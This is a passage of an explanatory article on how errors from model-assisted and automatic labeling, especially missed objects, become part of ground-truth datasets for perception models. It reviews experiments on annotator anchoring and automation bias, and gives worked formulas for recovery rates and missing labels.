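# Model-assisted pre-labeling and auto-labeling: how model errors enter ground truth

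## How a model's proposals become the reference labels

Model-assisted labeling uses one machine-learning model to label the data that engineers use to train or test another. It is common in machine perception, the branch of AI that turns camera images and lidar scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses) into a list of the objects in a scene. A perception model learns from labeled examples, such as street photographs with a box around each pedestrian. Drawing these boxes by hand is slow, so many teams have another model, called the labeling model, draw them first. These drafts are called pre-labels or proposals if a person then checks each one, and auto-labels otherwise.

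The finished labels become the ground truth, or reference labels, which engineers treat as correct when they train and score models. Ground truth is a record of what the labeling process found, which can differ from what was in the street. If reviewers miss a mistake by the labeling model, it becomes part of that record, and engineers then train or test later models on it.

### What a detector outputs

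An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a box (its position, width and height), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* that class and position are separate parts of the prediction, so a detector can detect a cyclist with high confidence and still put the box in the wrong place.

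The detector generates many more candidates than it returns. Someone has to choose a score below which candidates are discarded, and a reviewer using a labeling tool doesn't see the discarded ones.

Whether a box is right depends on how well it fits, which is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For three-dimensional lidar boxes, volume replaces area. Suppose the label and the proposal are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the proposal sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33.

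Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, use a common convention. A detection is a true positive if its class is correct and its IoU with a reference label exceeds 0.5. Any other detection is a false positive, and a reference label that no detection matches is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of detections that are right;
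- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real objects that the detector finds.

In practice, "real objects" means objects with a reference label, so a perfect box around an unlabeled pedestrian counts as a false positive.

Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall. Griffin and his co-authors, most of them at the data-tool company Voxel51, ran a general-purpose detector called YOLO-World over the 70,000 training images of BDD, a driving dataset in which people had drawn about 1.29 million boxes. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector produced 401,485 boxes, with a precision of about 0.80 and a recall of 0.25. At 0.8, it produced 21,053, with a precision of 0.945 and a recall of 0.015. YOLO-World had little training on views from a car, and a labeling model built for driving should do far better, but a higher threshold would still trade recall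 for precision. A strict threshold produces labels that look clean but leaves most objects unlabeled. Across eleven pairings of labeling model and dataset, Griffin and colleagues got the most precise labels at 0.8, but in all eleven the detector trained on those labels did worse than the ones trained on labels from lower thresholds.

### Who draws the boxes

Labeling from scratch involves people the most. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, used a thorough version of it to relabel four well-known datasets: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday photographs, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes. Annotators first put a point on everything that might belong to a given class. They did this in three rounds, each time seeing the existing points and adding any that were missing. Other annotators drew a tight box around each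 point, and at least eleven people then judged what each box contained. Blind annotation means labeling from the raw data without seeing any model output or earlier label. This process used no model proposals, but it wasn't blind because later annotators could see the earlier marks.

Correcting pre-labels gives people less to do. The reviewer opens an image that already has boxes and accepts, changes or deletes each one. The reviewer can also add missing boxes, but nothing in the image marks where they are needed. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues call this workflow standard for large datasets, and *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) names CVAT and Label Studio as labeling programs that offer it.

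In unchecked auto-labeling, people choose the model, the threshold and the list of classes, and the model's output goes straight into training. One variant in autonomous driving is offline labeling, in which a model labels each frame of a recorded drive with access to the frames that follow it.

The main attraction of auto-labeling is its low cost. Griffin and his co-authors estimated that drawing the 3.4 million boxes in the training sets of four datasets by hand would take 6,703 hours at seven seconds a box, and would cost about $124,000 at a commercial price per box. Their auto-labels took 1.27 hours on one rented processor and cost $1.18. Detectors trained on the auto-labels were less accurate, by an amount that varied with the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1 that summarizes precision and recall, a small detector trained on auto-labels scored 0.715 on Pascal VOC, against 0.756 with human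 labels. On BDD it scored 0.271, against 0.434.

Savings are smaller where a person still looks at every image. *GAZE* (2025) reports 28 to 32% less human time in annotation trials on long videos. *A YOLO-Based Semi-Automated Labeling Approach to Improve Fault Detection Efficiency* (2025) reports that labeling for a small railroad project took 4 to 5 hours with a detector's help and about 10 without. Saving time also lets teams label more data, and Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues argue that only a large volume of data can cover the rare but critical events in high-stakes fields such as driving.

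Teams also want consistency. People differ in where they draw an edge and what they count as a pedestrian, and a labeling policy can change halfway through a project. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) gives both problems as reasons to automate part of the work. But two reviewers who start from the same proposal may agree because each stays close to what is already on the screen, an effect called anchoring. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* warns that gains in speed can hide a steady drift toward the model's version.

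### Four ways for a label to be wrong

Schubert and colleagues name four types of label error. In a flip, the label has the wrong class, as when a cyclist is labeled "tram". In a shift, the box is misplaced. In a spawn, the label marks an object that doesn't exist, such as a "pedestrian" that is really a signpost. In a drop, a real object has no label.

These errors differ in how easily a reviewer notices them. A wrong class visibly contradicts the image. A misplaced box is harder to see, since a box that is a few pixels off still looks like a box around a person. An invented object at least leaves a box on the screen for the reviewer to check. An omission leaves no box to click on and no score to sort by, so an image with one unlabeled pedestrian looks the same as a finished one.

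Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that reviewers can find a wrong class or a bad box by verifying existing labels, but must review the complete image to find a missing label. A reviewer who has checked every box knows that the first task is finished, while the search for unlabeled objects has no clear end point. The same group relabeled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. Excluding very small figures and regions that KITTI marks as unlabeled, they found 228 people with no label and 156 with a badly fitting box.

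Omissions were also the most common error in the larger 2026 study. On COCO, Penquitt and colleagues counted missing boxes equal to 44% of the number of original labels, compared with 21% for misplaced boxes and 0.7% for boxes with the wrong class. They did not count invented objects separately. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or packed closely together. When the researchers kept only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed, missing boxes on COCO fell to 7.3% and misplaced ones to 9.5%. Misplaced boxes then outnumbered missing ones in three of the four datasets.

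Hand labeling has the same problem. For the 2026 study, experts reviewed samples of COCO and Pascal VOC, which people had labeled by hand, and found that the original labels lacked 13% and 19% of the visible objects, respectively. A labeling model can change the pattern of these omissions. Annotators get tired at different moments and overlook different people, at least in part, whereas a single model is likely to fail on the same kind of pedestrian throughout the dataset. A later model with a similar design may well have the same weakness.

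### One pedestrian behind a van

In a hypothetical example, a dataset contains 10,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them partly hidden by vehicles, street furniture or other people. The labeling model proposes a correct box for every pedestrian in plain view and misses 100 of the hidden ones. Reviewers then add boxes for 60 of those 100, a recovery rate of 60%.

| | All pedestrians | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
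| In the scenes | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Proposed by the labeling model | 9,900 | 900 |
| Added by reviewers | 60 | 60 |
| In the ground truth | 9,960 | 960 |
| Without a label | 40 | 40 |

The ground truth contains 99.6% of all pedestrians, which sounds excellent. For the partly hidden ones the figure is 96%.

One of the 40 is a woman stepping out from behind a parked van, with only her head and one shoulder visible. The labeling model gives her a score of 0.15, below the threshold of 0.3, so no box appears. The reviewer sees boxes around eleven other people, tightens two of them, and opens the next image. The effect of the missing box depends on whether the image goes into the training set or the test set.

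In the training set, the unlabeled woman behind the van becomes background, because detectors treat any region without a labeled box as background by default. Yu, Xuan and colleagues (2026) state this rule explicitly in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints*, a study of weed detection. When they compare a detector's boxes with the labels, they assign the label "background" to any group of overlapping boxes that contains no labeled box. This default affects the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Schubert and his co-authors compute the loss exactly as in training, and a confident detection on an unlabeled object makes it large. If the new model starts to recognize the woman, training pushes its score for her back down.

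Forty such cases in 10,000 are few and may do little harm overall. Schubert and his co-authors cite earlier experiments in which detectors lost little performance when some labels were missing. But all 40 come from the partly hidden group, so any harm would fall mainly there.

She has no label in the test set, so a new model isn't penalized for missing her, and detecting her counts as a false positive. A model that missed exactly these 40 people and detected everyone else would have a measured recall of 100%.

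Developers of automated vehicles often rely on a second sensor to catch what the first one misses. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* defines a channel as a device or group of devices that independently performs a specified function. A camera with its detector can be one channel, and a lidar with its own detector another. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines a common-cause failure as a failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause, and Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) adds that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. If both detectors are trained on the same labels, omissions in those labels could be such a root cause. Both detectors have learned from data in which the woman behind the van was background, so both may miss the next person who steps out the same way.

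## How often annotators accept a wrong proposal

A reviewer can make two mistakes with a box that is already on the screen: leaving a wrong one in place (undercorrection) or changing a right one (overcorrection). Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, define both as rates:

- undercorrection = wrong proposals accepted / all wrong proposals;
- overcorrection = right proposals rejected / all right proposals.

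To measure these rates, researchers must know which proposals are wrong. They can plant the errors themselves or have experts label the same data.

Measuring anchoring requires a comparison group that works without proposals. If 30 of 100 reviewers accept the label "pedestrian" on a cyclist, some of the 30 might have made the same mistake on an unlabeled image, and the comparison group can show how many. Two of the larger experiments on this step had no such group, so they measured how many errors survive a review but not how many of those errors the proposals caused.

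Survey researchers call a similar task dependent verification. A checker sees the code already given to someone's answer and decides whether it is right. Beck and colleagues drew on that field for four reasons why checkers accept an existing code: they save effort, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, trust a source they like, and expect a system's output to follow some logic.

### Visible errors and rule errors

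Beck and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States check figures from company reports. For each table of greenhouse gas emissions, workers saw one value "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values, imitating mistakes that language models make on this task, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone worked through the same ten tables. The first three were part of one of the experiment's treatments, so the scores come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong value.

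Participants caught 82% of the misspelled values, such as a number with two digits confused. They caught about 77% of the values taken from the wrong table cell, which belonged to another year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although these rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. The undercorrection rate therefore ranged from 18% for misspellings to 69% for rule errors. Lack of knowledge also led participants to reject a correct value. Only 21% accepted it, because recognizing it as correct required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

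Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong value and 55 seconds on screens with a right one, so a log of reviewing times wouldn't have helped locate the errors.

These percentages don't carry over directly to street images, because more than half of the scored values were wrong, far more than a usable labeling model would produce. Penquitt and colleagues also suspect that annotators settle into a pace or lose focus when most cases are clear. The ranking of which errors are harder to catch is more likely to apply to street images. A cyclist labeled "tram" is as obvious an error as a misspelled number. But when the image shows a person pushing a bicycle, the reviewer has to know whether the labeling policy counts that person as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Otherwise, a wrong proposal will look reasonable.

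### Where reviewers adjust boxes

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested how well people correct the position of a box. They gave each of 120 crowdworkers 15 street images from KITTI with a detector's boxes already drawn, for a total of 1,800 trials. Participants could move and resize the boxes but not change their class. Half saw plain boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders colored from blue to red according to the detector's estimate of the uncertainty in each box's position.

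Three of the researchers redrew the labels for all 97 images in the experiment, and the team scored every set of boxes by its average IoU with the redrawn ones. The original KITTI labels scored 84.7% and the detector's boxes 86.9%. Reviewers with plain boxes reached 88.28%, and reviewers with colored boxes 88.98%. Reviewers with plain boxes therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap between the detector's boxes and the redrawn labels, although a score of 100% isn't realistic because two careful people rarely put an edge on exactly the same pixel.

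Reviewers did change boxes, but often ones that already fit. The researchers counted a box as edited if it differed from the proposal by more than 1% in IoU, and compared these edits with the detector's uncertainty for 10,574 boxes. Without color cues, reviewers edited the uncertain boxes least. The odds of an edit fell by about 36% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the uncertainty.

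One possible reason is that the detector's uncertainty tends to be high where an object is partly hidden or the image is poor, and a person can't easily see the object's true edge there either. In the example of the 10,000 pedestrians, many of the uncertain boxes would probably belong to the 900 partly hidden people for whom the labeling model proposed a box.

Every participant started from the detector's boxes, so the experiment measures the effect of the color cues, not anchoring itself. No group labeled from scratch, and the original KITTI labels can't substitute for one because different people drew them under different instructions. The score also covered only objects the detector had proposed, so participants weren't penalized for overlooking a pedestrian the detector had missed.

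### Labeling with and without proposals

*Deep learning object detection as an assistance system for complex image labeling* (Leimkühler, Gravemeier and colleagues, 2021) reports the comparison that these two experiments lack. Thirty people drew boxes around paint scratches in 20 photographs of damaged cars. Fifteen started from unlabeled images, and the other fifteen corrected boxes from a detector. The detector had found only 24 of the 56 scratches and had drawn 21 boxes in the wrong places.

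Annotators who corrected the model's boxes needed 5.50 minutes on average, against 10.79 for those who started from scratch. Their precision was also higher (61% against 53%), as was their recall (59% against 51%), though neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the model's boxes saved time without harming quality.

The result counts against any general claim that proposals make labels worse. People found only about half of the scratches unaided, and in a task this hard even a poor detector can point out things they would have missed. But the experiment had only 15 people per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The gain in precision was about half that size and wasn't statistically significant, so a loss of the same size wouldn't have been either. Precision and recall also combine the detector's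 boxes with the ones people added, so they don't show how many of the detector's 21 wrong boxes people kept.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students sorted tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. A group of seven who worked without suggestions matched the experts' labels on 71% of the control tweets, while a second group who saw suggestions from a language model matched them on 91%.

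However, the control tweets came from the same 200 expert-labeled tweets used to train the model. The model's suggestions were right on 97% of them, compared with 68% on tweets held out from training. The students therefore saw only about two wrong suggestions among 60 control tweets, too few to show how they handle errors. They must also have rejected some right suggestions, or they would have scored closer to 97%. On the full set of tweets, the group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so its trust in the model didn't visibly grow. A high acceptance rate isn't in itself a problem if most of the suggestions are right.

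Penquitt and colleagues measured more directly how much a suggested class influences annotators. In their relabeling project, annotators saw a box with a suggested class and either confirmed it or chose another. For a random sample of 1,000 objects per dataset, and per group of classes in COCO, eleven annotators also named the class without a suggestion. The table shows how often annotators chose the suggested class with and without seeing the suggestion.

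| Objects | Without suggestion | With suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

Annotators' bias toward the proposed label was clear for Pascal VOC and strongest for kitchen items, where a cup can look like a bowl. It was weak or absent for KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues attribute such differences to how ambiguous the images are and how distinct the classes look. Some driving data did show the effect, since the average rose by six points for Cityscapes, which also contains street scenes.

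These suggestions came from other annotators, and people might trust a model's suggestions more or less. The version without suggestions also shuffled objects of all classes so that annotators couldn't fall into a routine of giving the same answer. The differences in the table therefore reflect both the suggestions and the shuffling. The comparison concerns only an object's class, so the lack of bias toward the suggested class on KITTI doesn't show whether people also correct the position of a box.

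### A formula for the pull of a proposal

Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, turned this pull into a simple model as part of a labeling method called CleverLabel. Let B be the share of annotators who would choose the proposed class without seeing the proposal, and A the share who choose it when they do see it. Then

A = δ + (1 − δ)B,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily people accept a proposal. (The researchers put a value just below 1, usually 0.99, in place of the 1.)

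If the labeling model proposes "pedestrian" for a blurred figure, and 60% of annotators would have chosen that label without the proposal, then with δ = 0.20 the share rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68. Of every 100 annotators, 40 would have chosen something else, and eight of those 40 accept the proposal.

The shift is then δ(1 − B), which grows as B shrinks, so proposals that few people would have chosen on their own gain the most. The table gives the shift for three values of δ.

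| Would choose the class unaided (B) | Accept it if δ = 0.10 | if δ = 0.20 | if δ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.5% | 96% | 98% |
| 60% | 64% | 68% | 83% |
| 10% | 19% | 28% | 62% |

The lowest and highest values of δ are close to measured ones. Schmarje and colleagues used annotations from an earlier user study to estimate δ at about 0.10 for CIFAR-10H, a set of tiny everyday photographs, 0.22 for images of turkeys, 0.36 for images of mouse bone and 0.58 for plankton. They suggest that people accept less likely proposals when the image quality is lower. In all four datasets, annotators chose the proposed class about 5 to 12 percentage points more often, on average, when they saw the proposal.

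The formula fits these data roughly. Schmarje and colleagues used it to simulate annotators' answers. Depending on the dataset, 2 to 5% of the simulated answers did not match the real ones, compared with 5 to 11% in a simulation that ignored the proposals. The formula was only slightly better on the turkey images.

A team that knows δ can also run the formula backward to estimate what people would have answered without the proposal:

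B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ).

With A = 0.68 and δ = 0.20, this gives 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 again. On the four datasets, CleverLabel removed 20% to 65% of the shift toward the proposed class. It combines this correction with a second step that mixes in the usual confusions between classes.

The correction is hard to use for labeling at scale because it needs A, the share of annotators who accept a proposal, and so requires many people to judge the same object. Schmarje and colleagues found that the backward formula helped mainly with 20 or more annotations per image. With a single reviewer, A can only be 1 or 0, which leaves no meaningful share to correct. A team with one reviewer per image can still use the formula to measure how strongly proposals influence annotators, by having a group of people label a sample both with and without proposals. The team would need its own sample, since δ varied almost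 sixfold between four datasets. The formula also covers only the choice of a class, so it can't correct a box that is a few pixels off.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Teams often check labels by having two people label the same image and counting how often they agree. This works only if they make mistakes independently, and reviewers anchored on the same proposal don't.

The formula shows that a wrong proposal can make annotators agree more often while making them less accurate. Suppose half of all annotators would label a half-hidden cyclist as a pedestrian. Without a proposal, each annotator is right 50% of the time, and two of them agree with a probability of 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%. If the labeling model proposes "pedestrian" and δ is 0.58, as for the plankton images, the share who say "pedestrian" rises to 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. Two annotators then agree with a probability of 0.79²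 + 0.21² = 67%, but each is right only 21% of the time.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* reports a case in which agreement rose but measured quality stayed about the same. Eighteen volunteers marked when events began and ended in surveillance videos and labeled each event as normal or abnormal. Each person labeled five videos from scratch and five with a model's pre-labels, which reduced the average labeling time by 23%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while their match with a human consensus rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. Most of the extra agreement was about timing, as the spread of start and end times shrank but the variety of labels hardly changed.

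The volunteers edited most of the proposed segments. They moved the boundaries of 65% and relabeled 50%, often doing both to the same segment, and left 24% unchanged. But they never deleted one. They may have revised the model's list of events without asking whether each event belonged there. If so, they were anchored in a way that counting edits can't reveal.

The consensus is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the researchers built it from all six annotations of each video, including those made with pre-labels. If the model's mistakes biased those annotations, they also biased the consensus in the same direction, so steady agreement with the consensus doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy.

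In the tweet study by Beck, Lee and colleagues, agreement beyond chance was 0.48 among students without suggestions and 0.78 among those given suggestions from the fixed model. The four experts who had written the labeling guidelines reached only 0.54 on their own tweets. The students with suggestions probably agreed more because they had all seen the same answers, since students with no training beyond the guidelines are unlikely to have understood them that much better than the people who wrote them. These answers were nearly always right on the control tweets, so accuracy rose along with agreement, but a worse model could have raised agreement just as much.

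Beck and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier studies that used agreement to show that pre-labels produce good data. They also cite work on text labeling in which errors made with pre-labels were more systematic, while errors made by people alone were more random. Having several annotators vote on a label partly cancels out random errors but not shared ones.

### Choices in the review step

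A team can change how much effort it takes to reject a proposal. In the scratch experiment, accepting a box took no action, while rejecting it meant deleting or redrawing it. Beck and colleagues tested this kind of imbalance by randomly assigning participants to two versions of a task. Participants who marked a value as wrong also had to enter the right one in the first version, but not in the second.

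The paper's abstract emphasizes that people who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong values. But they also rejected fewer right values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). In a regression that accounted for other differences between participants, having to supply a correction didn't change accuracy.

The effect of required corrections on a dataset depends on how many proposals are wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, that 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that requiring corrections raises undercorrection from 30 to 35% and lowers overcorrection from 10 to 8%. The dataset then keeps 2.5 more wrong labels but loses 19 fewer right ones, which is an improvement by simple count. However, the additional wrong labels all come from the labeling model and may reflect its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the proposals and another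 correct the rejected ones. This would remove the reason to accept a value just to save effort, but they didn't test it.

Uncertainty cues have some experimental support. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues colored the boxes, participants edited uncertain ones more often instead of less often, and their average IoU rose by 0.7 points. They also took 7% less time per image, though the evidence for this was weaker. The gain in quality was concentrated in the harder images, and it was statistically significant only in the medium and difficult two-thirds once the researchers controlled for the initial quality of the detector's boxes.

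Cues can also lead reviewers to miss errors. Participants who saw them edited the "certain" boxes less than the other group did. This saves effort if those boxes are accurate, but a detector can assign low uncertainty to a wrong box, and the blue border then draws the reviewer's attention away from the error. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues recommend checking the uncertainty estimates against real errors each time the model is retrained, sending some low-uncertainty boxes for explicit review, and tracking how often people correct them.

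The evidence for paying for accuracy is weaker. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. The last explanation fits the low score on rule errors, since money doesn't help people who don't know the rule. Training reviewers in the labeling policy might do more, but the experiment didn't compare trained and untrained people.

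Showing people early on that the model makes mistakes didn't help either. Half of the participants saw three wrong values at the start and the other half saw three right ones, and both groups did equally well on the remaining seven. It is therefore doubtful that a warm-up with planted errors would make reviewers more careful. But Beck and colleagues propose spreading planted errors throughout a job, which would let a team estimate its undercorrection rate for each type of error.

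Who reviews the proposals seems to matter more. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation. The more skeptical half were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong values, though they also rejected more right ones. The link between a favorable attitude and lower accuracy remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptical participants may explain the difference. The finding is still some reason for caution about letting a labeling model's developers be its only reviewers. Beck and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI researchers and recommend a large and varied group of annotators instead.

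A few reviewers hardly review. Beck, Lee and colleagues removed one student who accepted almost every suggestion after less than a second on average, while everyone else took at least seven seconds. Logs can reveal such extreme cases, but they can't be used to locate ordinary errors.

For ambiguous images, Schmarje and colleagues recommend showing annotators proposals if a small bias is acceptable. If it isn't, they recommend proposals only where they make labeling more than about three times as fast, and then correcting for the bias. The speedups in the comparisons above were smaller. Pre-labels made video labeling 1.3 times as fast and scratch labeling about twice as fast, and Penquitt and colleagues found that naming a class took about twice as long without a suggestion. The threshold is rough, and it is probably too strict for large, clear objects, where proposals have little influence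 on annotators.

If two people review each object, a team can also hide the proposal from one of them. Suppose the labeling model proposes a wrong class that 10% of annotators would have chosen unaided. If δ is 0.20, 28% accept it when they see it. The probability that both reviewers choose the wrong class is 0.28² = 7.8% if both see the proposal, 0.28 × 0.10 = 2.8% if one works blind, and 1% if both do. This assumes that the two work separately and that one person's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. A blind reviewer needs more time, so a team could use one only for the classes where its own comparison shows that seeing the proposal strongly influences annotators.

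## Finding the objects the model did not propose

Because the woman behind the van has no box, the reviewer must first notice her and then decide that a head and a shoulder count as a pedestrian. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a study of people looking for cancers in mammograms, calls these steps the search stage and the decision stage. Cues from detection software can affect both. In one of the study's experiments, a cue in the wrong place made participants more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass.

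### Why the search ends early

Reviewers have to decide when to stop searching, and people stop sooner when they rarely find anything. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. One explanation is that people looking for something rare give up before searching the whole image, and also want more evidence before they report a target.

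A better labeling model may lower the recovery rate because it makes omissions rarer. Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians are spread over 1,000 images, and the 100 that the model misses are all in different images. A reviewer then has nothing to add in 900 images. If the model misses only 50, that number rises to 950.

Proposals can also shorten the search directly. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a letter T among rotated L's. One group saw no cues. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter in every image with a T. The circle marked the T 75% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. When it marked the wrong letter, the 75% group found the T 42% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw no circles. The 25% group found it 62% of the time, so they apparently kept searching.

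The reliable circles still helped overall, raising the share of T's found from 63% to 78%. A team that tracked only this total would overlook the loss among unmarked targets. The loss may be larger or smaller in street scenes, since each image had at most one T and a street can have a dozen pedestrians. But *The message matters* describes the same pattern in earlier mammogram experiments, where people missed more of the cancers that the software failed to mark than they did without any software.

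### From recovery rate to missing labels

Let m be the share of real objects that the labeling model misses, and r the share of those that reviewers add. Out of N objects, the model misses mN and reviewers add rmN, so mN(1 − r) remain without a label. Dividing by N gives the share of objects left out of the ground truth:

q = m(1 − r).

For the partly hidden pedestrians, m is 0.10 and r is 0.60, so q = 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%, or 40 people. If r were only 0.20, q would be 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%, or 80 people. If the labeling model instead missed twice as many pedestrians and r stayed at 0.60, q would also be 8%.

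The formula assumes that reviewers keep every correct proposal. If they delete a share d of the correct proposals, q grows by (1 − m)d. Deleting 1% of them would raise q from 4% to 4.9%.

Changing m in the formula while holding r constant is also risky. Suppose a better model halves m to 0.05, but reviewers search less because omissions are rarer, and r falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Then q drops from 4% to 3%, whereas it would drop to 2% if r stayed constant.

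An average r can mask a kind of object that reviewers almost never recover. The next table splits the 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians into two groups, using invented numbers that add up to the same totals as before.

| | More of the body visible | Only head and shoulder visible | All partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the labeling model | 60 | 40 | 100 |
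| Added by reviewers | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Recovery rate (r) | 95% | 7.5% | 60% |
| Left out of the ground truth (q) | 0.3% | 37% | 4% |

Of the 40 unlabeled people, 37 show only a head and a shoulder, and the ground truth is missing more than a third of all such people. A split like this is plausible because both models and reviewers have trouble spotting a person who is mostly out of view. A team therefore needs a separate r for each kind of object it cares about.

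### What a draft does to recovery

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) directly compares r with and without a model's marks in breast screening. Ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

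Sensitivity was 32 percentage points higher without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes it as "32 percent higher", but the relative difference was 82%. With AI, sensitivity fell by 45%, from about ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six. These figures apply only to cancers that the AI missed, so they don't measure its effect on screening as a whole.

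If reviewers of street images lost as much, the share of hidden pedestrians missing from the ground truth would more than double. With m at 0.10, it would rise from 2.9% at a recovery rate of 71% to 6.1% at a rate of 39%.

But the study was small, used one vendor's software, and always put the unaided session first. Readers also correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, 39% with AI and 21% without. The lower sensitivity and the higher clearing rate both mean that readers called fewer women back for further tests in the second session. Part of the drop in sensitivity could therefore reflect a general reluctance to call women back, whatever the AI had marked.

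Eye tracking gives some evidence that readers searched less. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. This decline of about 6% is far smaller than the loss in sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at some of the unmarked cancers and dismissed them.

Looking at less of an image isn't always harmful. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers thinks this focus can improve screening. It should help where the marks are right, but any harm would come from radiologists missing cancers that the AI didn't mark.

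Results from text labeling are more favorable to drafts. In *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency*, Greinacher and Horn (2018) asked 66 people without labeling experience to mark the names of people and organizations in 14 German news articles. Participants had a draft for only half of the text. Depending on the group, the draft was correct for 10%, 50% or 90% of the 310 names. The researchers generated the drafts themselves, copying the mix of errors made by a real model, about 70% of which were omissions.

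The 10% draft made no significant difference. With the 50% draft, the share of correct annotations rose from 83.9% to 87.6%, the number of missed names fell by 36%, and the average time per annotation fell from 8.2 to about 6.5 seconds. The 90% draft also improved the results. Annotators can therefore miss less when they start from a draft with many gaps than when they work alone, even if the draft makes them search less.

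Greinacher and Horn didn't report how many of the unproposed names people added, but their averages give a rough lower limit. If 87.6% of all names ended up with a correct label, the draft supplied at most 50 of those percentage points, so people must have got at least 37.6 of the other 50 right, or 75%. Without a draft, they got 83.9% of names right. People may therefore have searched less well for names that lacked a correct proposal, even though the total rose, but these figures don't prove it.

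For driving images, evidence has to be extrapolated from tasks like these, because no published experiment appears to have removed correct boxes from draft labels for street scenes and counted how many of them human reviewers restored. In the KITTI experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, participants only adjusted the boxes they were given.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) comes closest, but it tested software rather than people. The researchers deleted a detector's correct boxes for objects that would require a car to brake, then tested several methods of finding those objects. Rechecking the detector's least confident remaining boxes recovered 47 to 73% of the objects, depending on the test set. Another method recovered 85 to 97% by testing how the car's planner would respond to hypothetical objects and using the results to choose where to look. Starting from the existing boxes is a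 poor way to find objects that have none, and this could well be true of people too.

### Rare objects and majority votes

Rarity can increase misses even when people see no proposals. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a medical labeling platform. Users judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. A fifth of the unlabeled images showed blasts. Users got feedback on the one image in three that had a known answer.

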